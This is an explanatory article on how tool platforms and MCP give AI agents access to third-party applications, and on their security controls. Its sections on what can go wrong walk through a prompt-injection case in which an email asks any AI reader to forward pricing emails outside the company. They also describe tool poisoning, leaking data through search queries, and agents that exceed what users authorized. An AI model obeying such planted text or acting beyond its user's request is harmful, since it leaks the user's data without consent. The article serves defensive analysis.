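# Tool platforms for AI agents: access to thousands of third-party actions and its security

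## How a platform gives an AI agent thousands of actions

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads a task, then calls outside functions and reads their results until it has finished. Each function it can call is a tool, such as "create a Salesforce record" or "send an email". A language model alone only produces text, so an agent can act in the world only through its tools. Programmers used to write these one at a time, and a tool platform saves them most of that work. It supplies a catalogue of ready-made tools for other companies' applications, stores the credentials that give an agent access to its users' accounts, and carries out the calls. Paragon's ActionKit, Composio and Zapier MCP are tool platforms. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT have directories that do much the same for their own users.

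An agent with such access reads text written by strangers while it has free access to a company's records, and people in the field disagree about how to make that safe. Some would send every call through a managed platform that applies policy and keeps logs. Some rely on models that resist manipulation, backed by automated checks. Others want limits that hold even if someone fools the model. Judging between these approaches requires knowing roughly how the systems work.

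### One request from start to finish

Suppose a software company has built a sales assistant that reads Gmail, updates Salesforce (a database of customers and deals) and posts to Slack (a workplace chat service). A salesperson asks it to check whether Acme has replied about the contract and, if so, to update the deal and tell the team. A similar product, OpenAI's ChatGPT for Sales, connects to more than 20 workplace applications, including Salesforce, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Links ChatGPT for Sales to More Than 20 Business Apps* (2026).

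The salesperson first has to give the assistant access to her three accounts. The standard way to do this is OAuth, which lets a user authorize one application to act in another without sharing a password. She follows a link to Google's sign-in page, where Google lists the permissions the platform has requested, and she approves them. Google then gives the platform a short code, which the platform exchanges for a token, a string of characters it sends with every later request. The permissions attached to the token are called scopes; one scope might cover reading mail and another sending it. Anyone who presents an ordinary token can use the access it carries. Access tokens usually expire soon, so the platform also keeps a longer-lived refresh token to obtain new ones while the user is away. Composio handles this whole process for the developer and maintains the connection, so the user doesn't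 have to reconnect the account in later sessions.

Next the assistant needs to know what it can do. With ActionKit, the developer's program sends one GET request, the ordinary web request for fetching something, and Paragon returns a list of tools in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. By default, as Paragon's *List Actions* explains, the list covers only the accounts this user has connected, and the tool for creating a Salesforce opportunity comes with whatever custom fields her company has added. Each entry has a name, a description for the model to read, and an input schema that fixes the arguments. Cut down to essentials, the entry for posting to Slack looks like this (the name and the two arguments are Paragon's, the descriptions illustrative):

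```json
{
  "name": "SLACK_SEND_MESSAGE",
  "description": "Post a message to a Slack channel",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "channel": {"type": "string", "description": "Where to post"},
      "message": {"type": "string", "description": "What to post"}
    },
    "required": ["channel", "message"]
  }
}
```

The developer's program puts this text in front of the model along with the salesperson's request. At each turn the model can then answer in prose or write a call, which is only more text, in a fixed form:

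```json
{
  "action": "SLACK_SEND_MESSAGE",
  "parameters": {
    "channel": "#sales",
    "message": "Acme accepted the contract terms this morning."
  }
}
```

The developer's program picks up the call, which has not yet had any effect in Slack, and passes it to the platform. For ActionKit, Paragon's *Tools API* requires the program to include a Paragon User Token, a signed statement of which user the call is for. If the user has connected two Slack accounts, a further header selects one of the stored credentials. The User Token grants access to Paragon but not to Slack, whose token stays with the platform.

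Composio has published the clearer account of what happens inside the platform. *Two questions every security review asks us* (O'Leary, 2026) traces a single call through the company's system. Composio matches the call to an organisation, a project and a user, checks it against the permissions an administrator has set, and refreshes the user's token if necessary. It then starts a container, a sealed-off environment that lasts only until the call returns. Inside the container, it decrypts the token, attaches it to the request and sends the request to the application. The token never enters the model's context, and the model's arguments can't change whose token the platform uses, because the developer's program fixed the user when it opened the session.

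The application returns a result to the platform, which passes it back to the assistant. In Paragon's *Run Action*, the sample result for a Slack message contains a success flag, the channel's identifier, a timestamp, the text, and the profile of the bot that posted it, which is named Paragon. All of this is added to the model's context, the text it uses to work out its next step. The result of the Gmail search, including Acme's email, was added the same way a moment earlier. By the time the assistant posts to Slack, its context is a single sequence containing the salesperson's request, descriptions by toolmakers she has never heard of, and a message from somebody at Acme. Only markers in the text and the model's training distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only read.

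### ActionKit

Paragon released ActionKit in early 2025; hunted.space dates its appearance on Product Hunt, a site for new software, to 27 March. In its launch post, *Introducing ActionKit*, Paragon argued that models had become good enough, and that agents were now held back by their isolation from customers' business data, since every application needed its own integration. Paragon demonstrated ActionKit with a sales assistant that found a contact in Salesforce, changed the contact's details as the user had asked, and then posted a summary in Slack.

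Developers can reach ActionKit's tools through the programming interface described above or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. MCP standardizes the messages between AI applications and servers, so each application does not need its own adapter for every platform. The application, or client, sends a server the message `tools/list` to get the tools' names, descriptions and schemas. To use a tool, it sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments and receives a result. According to Paragon's *Agentic Actions Across Integrations*, ActionKit's MCP server offers the same tools as the programming interface and adds sign-in links for accounts the user has not connected.

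The current version of the standard dates from 28 July 2026. It made MCP stateless and tightened its rules on authorization, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Under the older version, a client opened a session and then had to send every request to the same copy of the server. Now each request carries everything needed to answer it, so any copy of the server can respond, the Model Context Protocol project explains. The tool's name also travels in a header, where a gateway (a checkpoint through which an organisation routes all its tool calls) can read it without opening the rest of the message. Clients can keep a copy of the tool list for as long as the server permits. A server that has to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, gives the model an identifier, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument.

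Besides tools, ActionKit has triggers, which tell the developer's server when something happens in an application. Paragon's *Introducing ActionKit Triggers* explains that the developer subscribes to an event, such as a new Salesforce record, and Paragon sends a notice each time it occurs. Some applications can't send notices, so Paragon checks them at intervals and creates the notice itself. The notice contains the new data and identifies the user, the application and the stored credential. Paragon still labels triggers a beta. It lists starting an agent among their uses, so an agent can run without a person starting it. If the sales assistant starts work on every new Salesforce lead, and leads come from a form on the company's website, then any visitor to the site can start the assistant and write part of what it reads.

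The number of tools in ActionKit is hard to establish because published counts differ. *Agentic Actions Across Integrations* gives "hundreds" in one paragraph and "thousands" in the next. Paragon's product page, *Execute real-time actions with ActionKit*, gives "300+". The launch post gives "1000+" in its subtitle and thousands in its opening sentence. In its current documentation, Paragon claims thousands of tools and triggers combined.

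Some of this is surely because catalogues grow and old pages stay online. But companies can also differ in what they count as one tool. Creating a record in HubSpot, another sales database, could be one tool that takes the record type as an argument, or separate tools for contacts, companies and deals. The tool name HUBSPOT_CREATE_RECORD_CONTACTS suggests that Paragon splits them. A company can therefore multiply its count without adding any capabilities. The list of tools also depends on which accounts each user has connected. The useful number for safety is how many tools a given agent can currently call for a given user, which no product page can show.

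### The neighbouring products

Composio, like Paragon, sells to developers who are building agents, and its *Meta tools* puts the catalogue at more than 500 applications. Zapier MCP opens Zapier's older automation service to any MCP client, including Claude and ChatGPT, and Zapier keeps the credentials. Zapier's figures also vary. In late November 2026 it counted more than 9,000 applications and 40,000 actions, its term for the things an application can do, but its *How tools work*, revised five days later, gives a figure of more than 10,000 applications.

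The Claude and ChatGPT directories serve people who use those assistants and may not write code. According to Anthropic, a Claude user picks a connector, the bundle of tools for one application, signs in to the service, and can then set each tool to run freely, ask first or not run at all. ChatGPT users also connect accounts and can have ChatGPT act in some applications, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*. Outside developers submit their apps with MCP connection details, and OpenAI reviews them before listing, according to its *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*. OpenAI's newer Dots agents can reach more than 4,000 apps, by the company's own count in dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Moves ChatGPT Toward An Alternative To The Traditional App Store* (2026).

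| Product | Mainly for | Size, as its maker counts it | How tools reach the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragon's ActionKit | Companies that build agents into their own software | From "300+" to "thousands" of tools | The developer fetches a list, or a client connects by MCP |
| Composio | Developers of agents | 500+ applications | Six general-purpose tools search the catalogue and run what they find |
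| Zapier MCP | Users of existing AI applications; developers | 9,000+ or 10,000+ applications | Sixteen general-purpose tools, or a set the user fixes |
| Anthropic's directory | Users of Claude | Over 950 MCP servers | Claude loads connected services at the start or searches for them |
| OpenAI's apps | Users of ChatGPT | Over 4,000 apps for Dots, in dpa-AFX's report | The user connects apps that OpenAI has reviewed |

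OpenAI had tried something similar with ChatGPT plugins, which it launched in March 2023 with Zapier among the first partners and withdrew about a year later. Their successors were called "connectors" until OpenAI renamed them "apps" (Windows Report, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT App Directory and Opens Apps SDK in Preview*). By its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), OpenAI was using "plugins" again for ChatGPT add-ons. The first research on very large catalogues also dates from 2023. *ToolLLM* (Qin et al., 2023) collected more than 16,000 web interfaces from an online marketplace and trained a separate program to shortlist a few of them for each request. *Gorilla* (Patil et al., 2023) trained a model to write calls using documentation fetched at the time of the request. The models in both papers are long out of date, and their scores are no guide to present systems, but the platforms now sell the same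 approach of fetching a shortlist first.

### When the catalogue does not fit

The remedy addresses the limited space in the model's context. The model learns about a tool only from the description and schema placed there, which take up room that documents and conversation could use. Paragon's sample entry for creating a HubSpot contact has nine fields and runs to roughly 2,000 characters. Language models read text in units that are also called tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of four characters to a token, this one tool takes about 500 tokens, though the true figure is probably higher because JSON has many brackets and quotation marks. *Introducing ActionKit* mentions dozens of actions in each application. If the sales assistant has 25 tools for each of its three applications, and all are as long as this one, their descriptions take 37,500 tokens before the salesperson types anything.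 At the same length, a thousand tools would take 500,000 tokens, and Zapier's 40,000 actions would take 20 million, as much text as well over a hundred long novels.

Some of that text doesn't help the model. Several of the HubSpot descriptions, for example, contain advice to the developer about Paragon's settings screen. The sample also has a bug. It requires an argument called `recordType` but never defines it, and it forbids undefined arguments, so a program that applied the schema literally would reject every call.

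A long list may also lead the model to choose the wrong tool. ActionKit has one Slack tool for sending messages and another for direct messages, and a model that confuses them could post a private remark in a public channel. If a firm uses both HubSpot and Salesforce, the model has two plausible places to create a contact. There is little public evidence on how often current models make such mistakes as the list grows. Anthropic's *Manage Claude's tool access* (2026) advises users with ten or more connectors to have Claude load them selectively, both to improve accuracy and to save space, but gives no error rates. Paragon says it has tested its descriptions to improve tool calling, but it gives no figures either. Both firms can observe their own traffic, so their statements are some evidence that long lists do harm, but they don't show how much.

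The oldest way to shorten the list is to choose the tools in advance. A developer can ask ActionKit for only the tools of named applications, or of a category such as customer databases. The settings of Paragon's MCP server, which Glama's *Paragon MCP Server* reproduces, also let the developer name individual tools. In Zapier's "managed mode", the user picks a fixed set of actions and can lock particular values, so that a Slack tool, for example, always posts to the same channel. Choosing in advance adds no work for the model and makes the actions it can take predictable, but it fails when the user asks for something nobody foresaw.

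Tool search lets an agent handle requests that nobody planned for. Composio gives the model six "meta tools" instead of the full catalogue. The model describes the task, and the search tool returns matching tools and a suggested plan, and reports whether the user has connected the account. The model then fetches the full schemas, if it still needs them, and runs the tools. In Zapier's "agentic mode", the default for new servers, the agent searches for actions, enables the ones it needs and runs them. Claude's "on demand" setting works similarly but adds a step before the first call.

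Search also affects safety, because in agentic mode the agent adds to its own tools as it works, in response to whatever it has been reading, whereas in managed mode a person has already decided what it may do. Search can also make it less clear what a permission covers. A Claude user can choose "always allow" for a single tool, but Composio puts its whole catalogue behind one tool that runs up to 50 others at once. A user who always allows that tool has allowed everything the session can reach. Similarly, a gateway that reads only the tool's name in the message header cannot identify which other tools it is running.

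The third method lets the model write a program that calls the tools. Composio's "workbench" provides a sandboxed Python environment for this. To label several hundred emails, for example, the model can write a short script that loops through them. The emails stay out of the model's context unless the script prints them, which saves a great deal of space. This also prevents the model from following instructions in emails it never reads, though most useful work on emails involves reading some of them. Zapier is introducing a tool that creates a new action from code when no existing one fits the request, then runs it with access to the user's account. When this tool is switched on, nobody can list in advance everything the agent can do.

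### Where the same request can go wrong

In the salesperson example, the assistant might search her Gmail for the reply from Acme and find, below the signature, a request for any AI system reading the message to forward the five latest emails about pricing to an outside address. This is prompt injection, in which the model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. The model may well ignore the request. If it complies, the attacker gets the emails without stealing a password or breaking encryption, and the platform has worked as designed. O'Leary uses an older name, "confused deputy", for cases where an outsider gets a trusted party to misuse access it already has. Composio keeps the token out of the model's context, which stops the model from leaking it, but the model can still make harmful tool calls that use the token.

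An attacker could instead put the same line in a tool's description, which researchers call tool poisoning. The description of the Slack tool above is one harmless phrase, but whoever maintains the tool can change it. The model reads the description on every request that includes the tool, before it opens any email. If the agent finds its tools by search, the description may come from a connector that the salesperson never chose.

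Next, the forwarding depends on whether the assistant has permission to send mail. It only needed to read mail to answer her question. But she connected Gmail once, perhaps months ago, for everything the assistant might ever do, and OAuth has no record that today's task concerns Acme. If the scopes she approved included sending, the token still lets the assistant send mail.

Attackers could also target the tokens, which a platform stores for all the users of all its customers. Someone who obtained usable copies could read the salesperson's mail directly, without tricking an assistant.

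Finally, the platform records the call. Composio logs which tool ran, when, for which user and through which connection. By default it also keeps the full contents of each call for up to a year, though a developer can turn this off. Zapier lists every call in the user's history. In such logs, the forwarded emails would appear as an ordinary action on the salesperson's behalf, next to the Salesforce update she did ask for. Because the platform receives the call but not the conversation that led to it, an investigator would need the agent's own transcript to find out that Acme's email prompted the forwarding. The company that built the assistant may not have kept that transcript.

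## The case for a managed platform between agents and applications

The argument for a managed platform starts with the developer's workload. To connect the sales assistant to Gmail, Salesforce and Slack, its developer has to register with three companies, send users through three sign-in pages, encrypt the tokens, replace them before they expire, and notice when a user withdraws consent. A product with forty integrations requires this work for each one. The developer mostly cares about the assistant, so token storage gets less attention. The argument is that a team working alone will eventually leave tokens in a log or a configuration file, so one specialist should hold the tokens for everybody, refresh them, check each call against a policy and keep a record.

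A platform can also pay people to keep up with changes to MCP's authorization rules. MCP launched with no authorization framework, and each of the four revisions since then has changed how clients and servers should handle authorization (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*). A server written in the first year and not updated since is probably out of date. These arguments are plausible, but O'Leary, who makes Composio's case, gives no figures comparing leaks from platforms with leaks from integrations that developers build themselves.

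### What each check prevents

In O'Leary's September 2026 account of a call, the request first arrives with an API key, a secret that identifies the developer's program and gives it access to one project in Composio's system. Each connected account, token and trigger belongs to exactly one project, and Composio filters every database query by project. This keeps one customer's agent out of another customer's accounts and limits a stolen key to one project. Composio stores only hashes of the keys, from which nobody can recover the originals.

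Composio then resolves the request to an organization, a project and a user. Because the model can't change which user that is, an email telling the assistant to search the finance director's mailbox fails at this step. The check offers less protection against the developer's mistakes. If the software company serves fifty client firms from one project and a bug opens a session for the wrong user, Composio will use the wrong person's mail. O'Leary recommends a separate project for each client firm, which would limit such mix-ups to colleagues at the same firm.

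The platform then checks the request against a policy. An administrator sets limits for the whole organization, and within those limits the developer can restrict each session by application, by individual tool, or by tags that mark tools as read-only or destructive. Composio runs this check in ordinary program code, so persuasive text can't change the result. A prompt instruction such as "never delete a record" is less reliable, because a well-written email might persuade the model to ignore it. The email makes no difference if the administrator has switched off the deletion tool. According to Composio's *Quickstart*, a session can reach every application in the catalogue by default, so the check blocks nothing until someone restricts access.

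Running each call in its own container limits the damage an application's reply can do. A hostile or corrupted reply from Slack, for example, could exploit a bug in the program that reads it. An attacker who got in this way would find at most the one credential in use, and no other customer's work.

Neither the model nor the developer sees that credential, so neither can leak it. A developer who needs a Salesforce function missing from the catalogue can use Proxy Execute, which sends the request with the token attached and returns only the response. This keeps tokens out of the developer's logs and stops the developer from bypassing Composio's policies and records. The project's API key then becomes the secret to guard, because anyone who holds it can have Composio make calls without seeing a token. Storing many customers' tokens in one place also makes Composio a more attractive target,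 and it has had a breach.

Finally, an administrator who sees something wrong can change a session while it is running, or delete it to cut the agent off immediately. Most home-made integrations probably lack these controls.

All of this is Composio's description of its own product. O'Leary says an outside firm, AppSecure Security, tested the web application and APIs, and that Composio fixed every critical and high-severity finding. Composio provides a summary of the test on request.

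### What an administrator can switch off

The policy check can only enforce choices that somebody has made, and the products offer different choices.

| Product | Choosing tools | Separating reads from writes | Requiring approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActionKit | By application or category; by individual tool on the MCP server | No documented setting found | No documented setting found |
| Composio | By application, tool or tag | By tag | Experimental; the developer's program shows the request |
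| Claude | By organization and role, then by tool | An administrator can block write and delete tools | Tool by tool |
| ChatGPT | By workspace, by role on some plans, and by action where the app supports it | Separate switches | Four levels, from always asking to never asking |

Paragon's *ActionKit* has the most limited controls. Developers choose applications in the request that fetches the list of tools, and that choice determines which tools the model is shown. Paragon does not describe it as a limit on which calls will run, so a careful developer would also have the program reject any call to a tool it never offered the model.

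Composio's *Configuring Sessions* describes experimental settings that require human approval for a whole application, for one tool such as `GMAIL_SEND_EMAIL`, or for every tool with a given tag. When a call needs approval, Composio's software stops it by raising an error. The developer's program has to catch the error and show the request to a person. O'Leary writes that developers have to build human approval themselves, which is no longer entirely true because these settings stop the call for them.

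According to Anthropic, a member of an organization can use one of Claude's connectors only after owners have made it available to the organization and included it in her group's role, and she has signed in to her own account. Owners can also block a tool that writes or deletes data, or require approval before it runs, and users can do the same for themselves. Anthropic advises most organizations to start with read access and to add write access only after a group has shown that it needs it and whoever is responsible for the data agrees. Some organizations can replace the member's sign-in with central authorization through their identity provider, the system that manages employees' logins. Removing an employee from that system then also removes her connector access, according to Anthropic's *Authorize MCP connectors for your entire organization*.

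ChatGPT has the most settings. An administrator enables an app's read and write actions separately and decides whether actions the app adds later are turned on automatically, turned on only if they are read actions, or left off, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. Another setting determines when ChatGPT asks for approval. At the "allow low-risk actions" level, ChatGPT takes minor actions without asking and may ask about riskier ones or refuse them. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending a message and editing a record among the actions that may need extra review, so a salesperson at this level might have to approve both the Slack post and the Salesforce update. Agents that a company's staff build inside ChatGPT follow separate rules. Their write actions require approval by default, but the agent's author can change this,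 according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*.

The line between reading and writing is less firm than these switches imply. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* points out that a search tool sends the text of the search to whoever runs the service. A deceived assistant could put Acme's discount into a query to a website the attacker controls, and the attacker could read it in the server's logs. PromptArmor sells assessments of this kind of risk, but the point holds regardless, because any lookup on an outside service has to send something out. An administrator who allows only reads prevents the assistant from altering the Salesforce record, but not necessarily from disclosing its contents.

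### The argument for a gateway

Large companies apply the same reasoning to all their agents. Microsoft recommends that its own teams put every remote MCP server behind one gateway, so that a policy set once applies everywhere. The gateway authenticates and authorizes each call, limits the rate of calls and logs them. Teams choose servers from a vetted list. The software that runs the agent also has a list of permitted tools and blocks calls to any other tool, even if the model generates one.

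Without a gateway, each server has to enforce the rules itself, and how well it does so depends on who wrote it. One of Microsoft's security engineers warns that a single misconfigured server can give an AI "the keys to your data". Dhamsania describes enforcement at a gateway, by contrast, as "Uniform by construction".

Suppose, for illustration, that a company has twenty servers and each server's author has an independent 5 percent chance of leaving out a check. The chance that all twenty include it is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so the company probably has at least one unprotected server. If one team with the same 5 percent chance of error instead builds a single gateway for all twenty, a mistake is less likely but would expose every server. The average number of exposed servers is one in both cases. A gateway therefore reduces expected exposure only if its builders are more careful than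 the average server author, or if they can find and repair a mistake faster because there is only one place to look. Both seem likely at a company like Microsoft, but less certain at a firm that assigns nobody to run its gateway.

A second practical advantage is that a gateway can add rules to a server that the company didn't write and can't change. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, built a gateway for its own staff. Its *WriteGuard* gives every tool a risk tier and an on/off setting without altering the MCP server behind it. The tier determines whether WriteGuard permits a call and whether it logs the call.

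A gateway can only check what passes through it, and an employee can run an MCP server on a laptop and connect an agent to it directly. Microsoft is trying to find such servers from signals on employees' machines, in code repositories and in programming tools, but says it is still working toward automatic detection and complete logging of tool calls. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) agrees that too much depends on each implementer, but calls security proxies that understand MCP "limited and still maturing". Dhamsania therefore overstates the agency's position when he says that it and Microsoft have independently reached the same answer.

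Salesforce, which runs its own MCP server, objects for a different reason. Its *Best Practices* warns customers against building a custom proxy around its ordinary programming interface instead, because the proxy would bypass Salesforce's security controls and remove its record of individual requests. Salesforce has a commercial interest in keeping agents on its own server, just as Composio has one in the opposite arrangement. Part of the objection also depends on which credential the proxy uses. According to Salesforce's *Security Best Practices*, each MCP call runs with the permissions of the user who authorized it, and the audit trail names that user. The ordinary interface also enforces the user's permissions, so they should remain intact if a platform uses the user's own token, but would be lost if a proxy made every call through one powerful company account. The warning has less force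 against a gateway that passes calls on to Salesforce's server, since Salesforce can still apply its own controls.

### The forwarded emails

Suppose the model complies with the request in Acme's email to forward five messages about pricing, and the session includes Gmail's tool for sending mail. The project key is valid, the session belongs to the salesperson, and her administrator has allowed sending. So Composio starts a clean container and attaches her token, and Gmail delivers the messages to the attacker.

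Every check has worked. Together they establish that the salesperson's session is allowed to send mail, but none of them compares the call with what she asked for, so the attacker did not need her token.

O'Leary doesn't claim otherwise, but he argues that a deceived agent still has only the session's permissions, so the developer should give each session only the tools it needs. This works against the attack described here. The assistant needs to read Gmail, update Salesforce and post to Slack, but not send email. If the developer switches off the sending tool, the forwarding fails however persuasive the message is. A developer working alone could build the same restriction, but Composio provides it as a setting.

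An attacker who knew this could instead ask the assistant to reveal the lowest price the company will accept. Slack lets companies share channels with outside firms, so if the sales team shares one with Acme, the assistant could post the price there with the same tool it uses to update the team. The attacker could also ask it to change the deal's value in Salesforce. The assistant needs both tools to do its job, so the developer can't remove either. She can limit what they can do, for example by fixing the Slack channel in advance, as Zapier's managed mode allows, or by having a person approve each write. She can also filter sensitive material out of results before the model reads them, a step O'Leary leaves to her application.

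These measures are sensible, but they are hard to reconcile with the argument for using a platform, which depends on the developer being too busy to store tokens properly. The same developer now has to decide which tools each session needs, fix the channel, write the approval screen and build the filter. A company with a security team can do much of this centrally. For everyone else, much depends on the defaults, which differ between vendors. OpenAI generally leaves new apps off for Enterprise and Edu customers until an administrator enables them, but apps on its Business plan are on by default. Composio's default session can reach the whole catalogue, including the Gmail tool that the sales assistant didn't need.

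## The case for robust models and automated checks over constant human approval

If the salesperson had been required to approve each email, she could have stopped the forwarding, provided she read the request before clicking. But Anthropic and OpenAI argue that people who must approve every step soon stop reading the requests, and that agents are useful because they have access to so much. The companies would rather train models to ignore instructions planted in the content they process, add classifiers (models that sort content or actions into safe and unsafe), and ask a person only about exceptional cases.

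Anthropic writes in *How we contain Claude across products* that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine there, and Anthropic says it makes its developers more productive. The company divides the risk into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have lowered the chance, while wider access raises the possible damage. If the possible damage grows tenfold, the chance has to fall by more than nine-tenths to reduce the expected loss. The case for broad access therefore depends on how good the models and checks are.

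### Whether people read the prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93 percent of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97 percent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) cite the 93 percent figure in arguing that users tend to approve broad increases in an agent's authority so they can get on with their work.

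A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users approve requests without reading them. Most requests are for harmless commands, so a user who read each one carefully would also approve nearly all of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99 percent of the requests it receives, and presents this as a strength. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes but only 3 percent of single requests. Users may examine plans more carefully, but they can also reject a plan because they want the work done another way.

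Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5 percent of those shown after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

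Approval fatigue would explain the decline over a session, but not why fresh testers missed five out of six. The testers had no code of their own to lose and may have cared mostly about finishing, so people guarding their own files might do better. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands people or auto mode blocked in this study, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

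*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, an independent analysis from scalex.dev, covers a browser game in which players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands against the clock. Over some 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player caught two-thirds of the threats. But about a third of the commands were threats, the players knew to look for them, and people who choose to play such a game may be more alert than most. Their caution also led them to refuse many harmless commands, including a routine one for clearing old build files, which was blocked 45 percent of the time. The game's author reads Anthropic's study as confirming fatigue and doesn't claim that it conflicts with his own data. Together, the two results suggest that people notice danger much more often when they expect it and meet it regularly, which is a reason to ask them rarely and only about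 suspicious calls.

Many users already skip approval prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that about half of command-line users have written rules that approve some commands in advance. Many of these rules are broad enough to let almost any program run. Trębacz and colleagues found a sizable minority doing the same inside OpenAI. For these users, automated review replaces very little human review.

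Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with those in auto mode, using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. However, users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and developers might well prefer manual approval for riskier work.

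### How the system decides on one call

Suppose the sales assistant works the way Anthropic describes for Claude Code. It searches Gmail and finds Acme's email, which contains the request to forward her pricing messages.

A probe scans the search result before the model reads it. If the text looks like an attempt to manipulate the model, the probe adds a warning that the content is suspect and an instruction to keep to the user's request. It leaves the email in place because the salesperson needs the answer about the contract. The model's training is the next defence. OpenAI says in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail at this point because the model refuses.

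If the model does write a call to forward the emails, fixed rules apply first. File reads and text searches run immediately because they change nothing. Edits inside the project folder also run, since a programmer can review and undo them. Users can approve narrow kinds of command in advance, but auto mode suspends any rule that would let the agent run arbitrary programs. Most other calls, including those to outside services such as Gmail, go to the classifier.

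The classifier is a second model. Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls. Here it would receive the salesperson's original request, a Gmail search, and a proposed message to an address she never mentioned. It wouldn't receive Acme's email, so the email couldn't persuade it. It also wouldn't need the email to determine that she never asked for pricing messages to be sent outside the company.

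Anthropic leaves the agent's explanations out of the classifier's input because a deceived agent might argue that the user had already agreed. In tests of other inputs, the classifier was worse at catching actions that went beyond the request when it was given the explanations and results. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when given only the tool calls, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

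Withholding the results from the classifier can make false information harder to catch. Suppose Acme falsely claims in an email that the salesperson's manager has agreed to a lower price, and the assistant enters that price in Salesforce. The update matches the salesperson's request, and the classifier has nothing to compare the new price with.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers with a single yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags the call, the classifier reviews the same material again and reasons about what the action would do and whether the user authorized it. An action isn't authorized just because it serves the user's goal. A request to "clean up old branches", for instance, doesn't allow the agent to delete versions of the code on a server the whole team shares.

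When a call is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. The sales assistant would probably then update Salesforce without forwarding anything. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking its user for approval, or stops if no user is present. The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets outside the company. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

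OpenAI's Auto-review, for its programming agent Codex, relies more on a sandbox. Codex can work freely inside it, and a separate reviewing agent checks only requests to act outside it. Trębacz and colleagues report an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, Codex found a safer way four times and asked a person three times, whereas manual approval would have interrupted someone 720 times. OpenAI describes the change as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox keeps its limits.

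ChatGPT has a narrower check for information from the conversation being sent to a third party. According to OpenAI, when the check finds such a transfer, ChatGPT either shows the user what it would send and asks her to confirm, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to try something else.

### What the classifier's mistakes cost

A classifier can block a harmless call (a false positive) or let a dangerous one through (a false negative). Anthropic measured both kinds of error in March, and the results show how much of one it had to accept to reduce the other.

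| | Harmless calls blocked, in 10,000 real calls by staff | Dangerous actions missed, in 52 real cases | Data theft missed, in 1,000 artificial cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents about 810 needless blocks for every 10,000 harmless calls, but it also lets through about ten more of every 100 dangerous calls like those in the 52 real cases. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because frequent false alarms would lead users to switch the checks off again.

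The 17 percent comes from only 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, so by the usual statistical estimate the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent to it. If a salesperson writes "follow up with Acme" and the assistant decides to offer a discount in the follow-up, a classifier could likewise treat the request as consent to the discount.

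A false positive usually leads to one retry, but it takes more work if a person has to settle it. Suppose, for illustration, that one call in a thousand is dangerous, and that the classifier blocks 0.4 percent of harmless calls and misses 17 percent of dangerous ones. Out of 100,000 calls, it would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. Someone reviewing only the blocked calls would read 483 instead of 100,000, and about one in six would be dangerous. She would have much more reason to pay attention, as the players of the browser game did, but she would never see the 17 dangerous calls that the classifier missed.

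Outside testing has helped reduce the misses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks that Apollo had never shared with Anthropic, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had seen. But all of these attacks were synthetic, so the results reveal little about the miss rate in ordinary use.

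### Predicting what a user would allow

Auto mode's rules are largely the same for everyone, though a user or administrator can change some settings. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues instead tried to predict each person's decisions. They asked 205 people what data they would let a personal assistant share with outside tools in scenarios from areas such as health, finance and entertainment. Their system shows a language model some of a person's earlier decisions, then combines the model's prediction with the choices of people who decided similarly.

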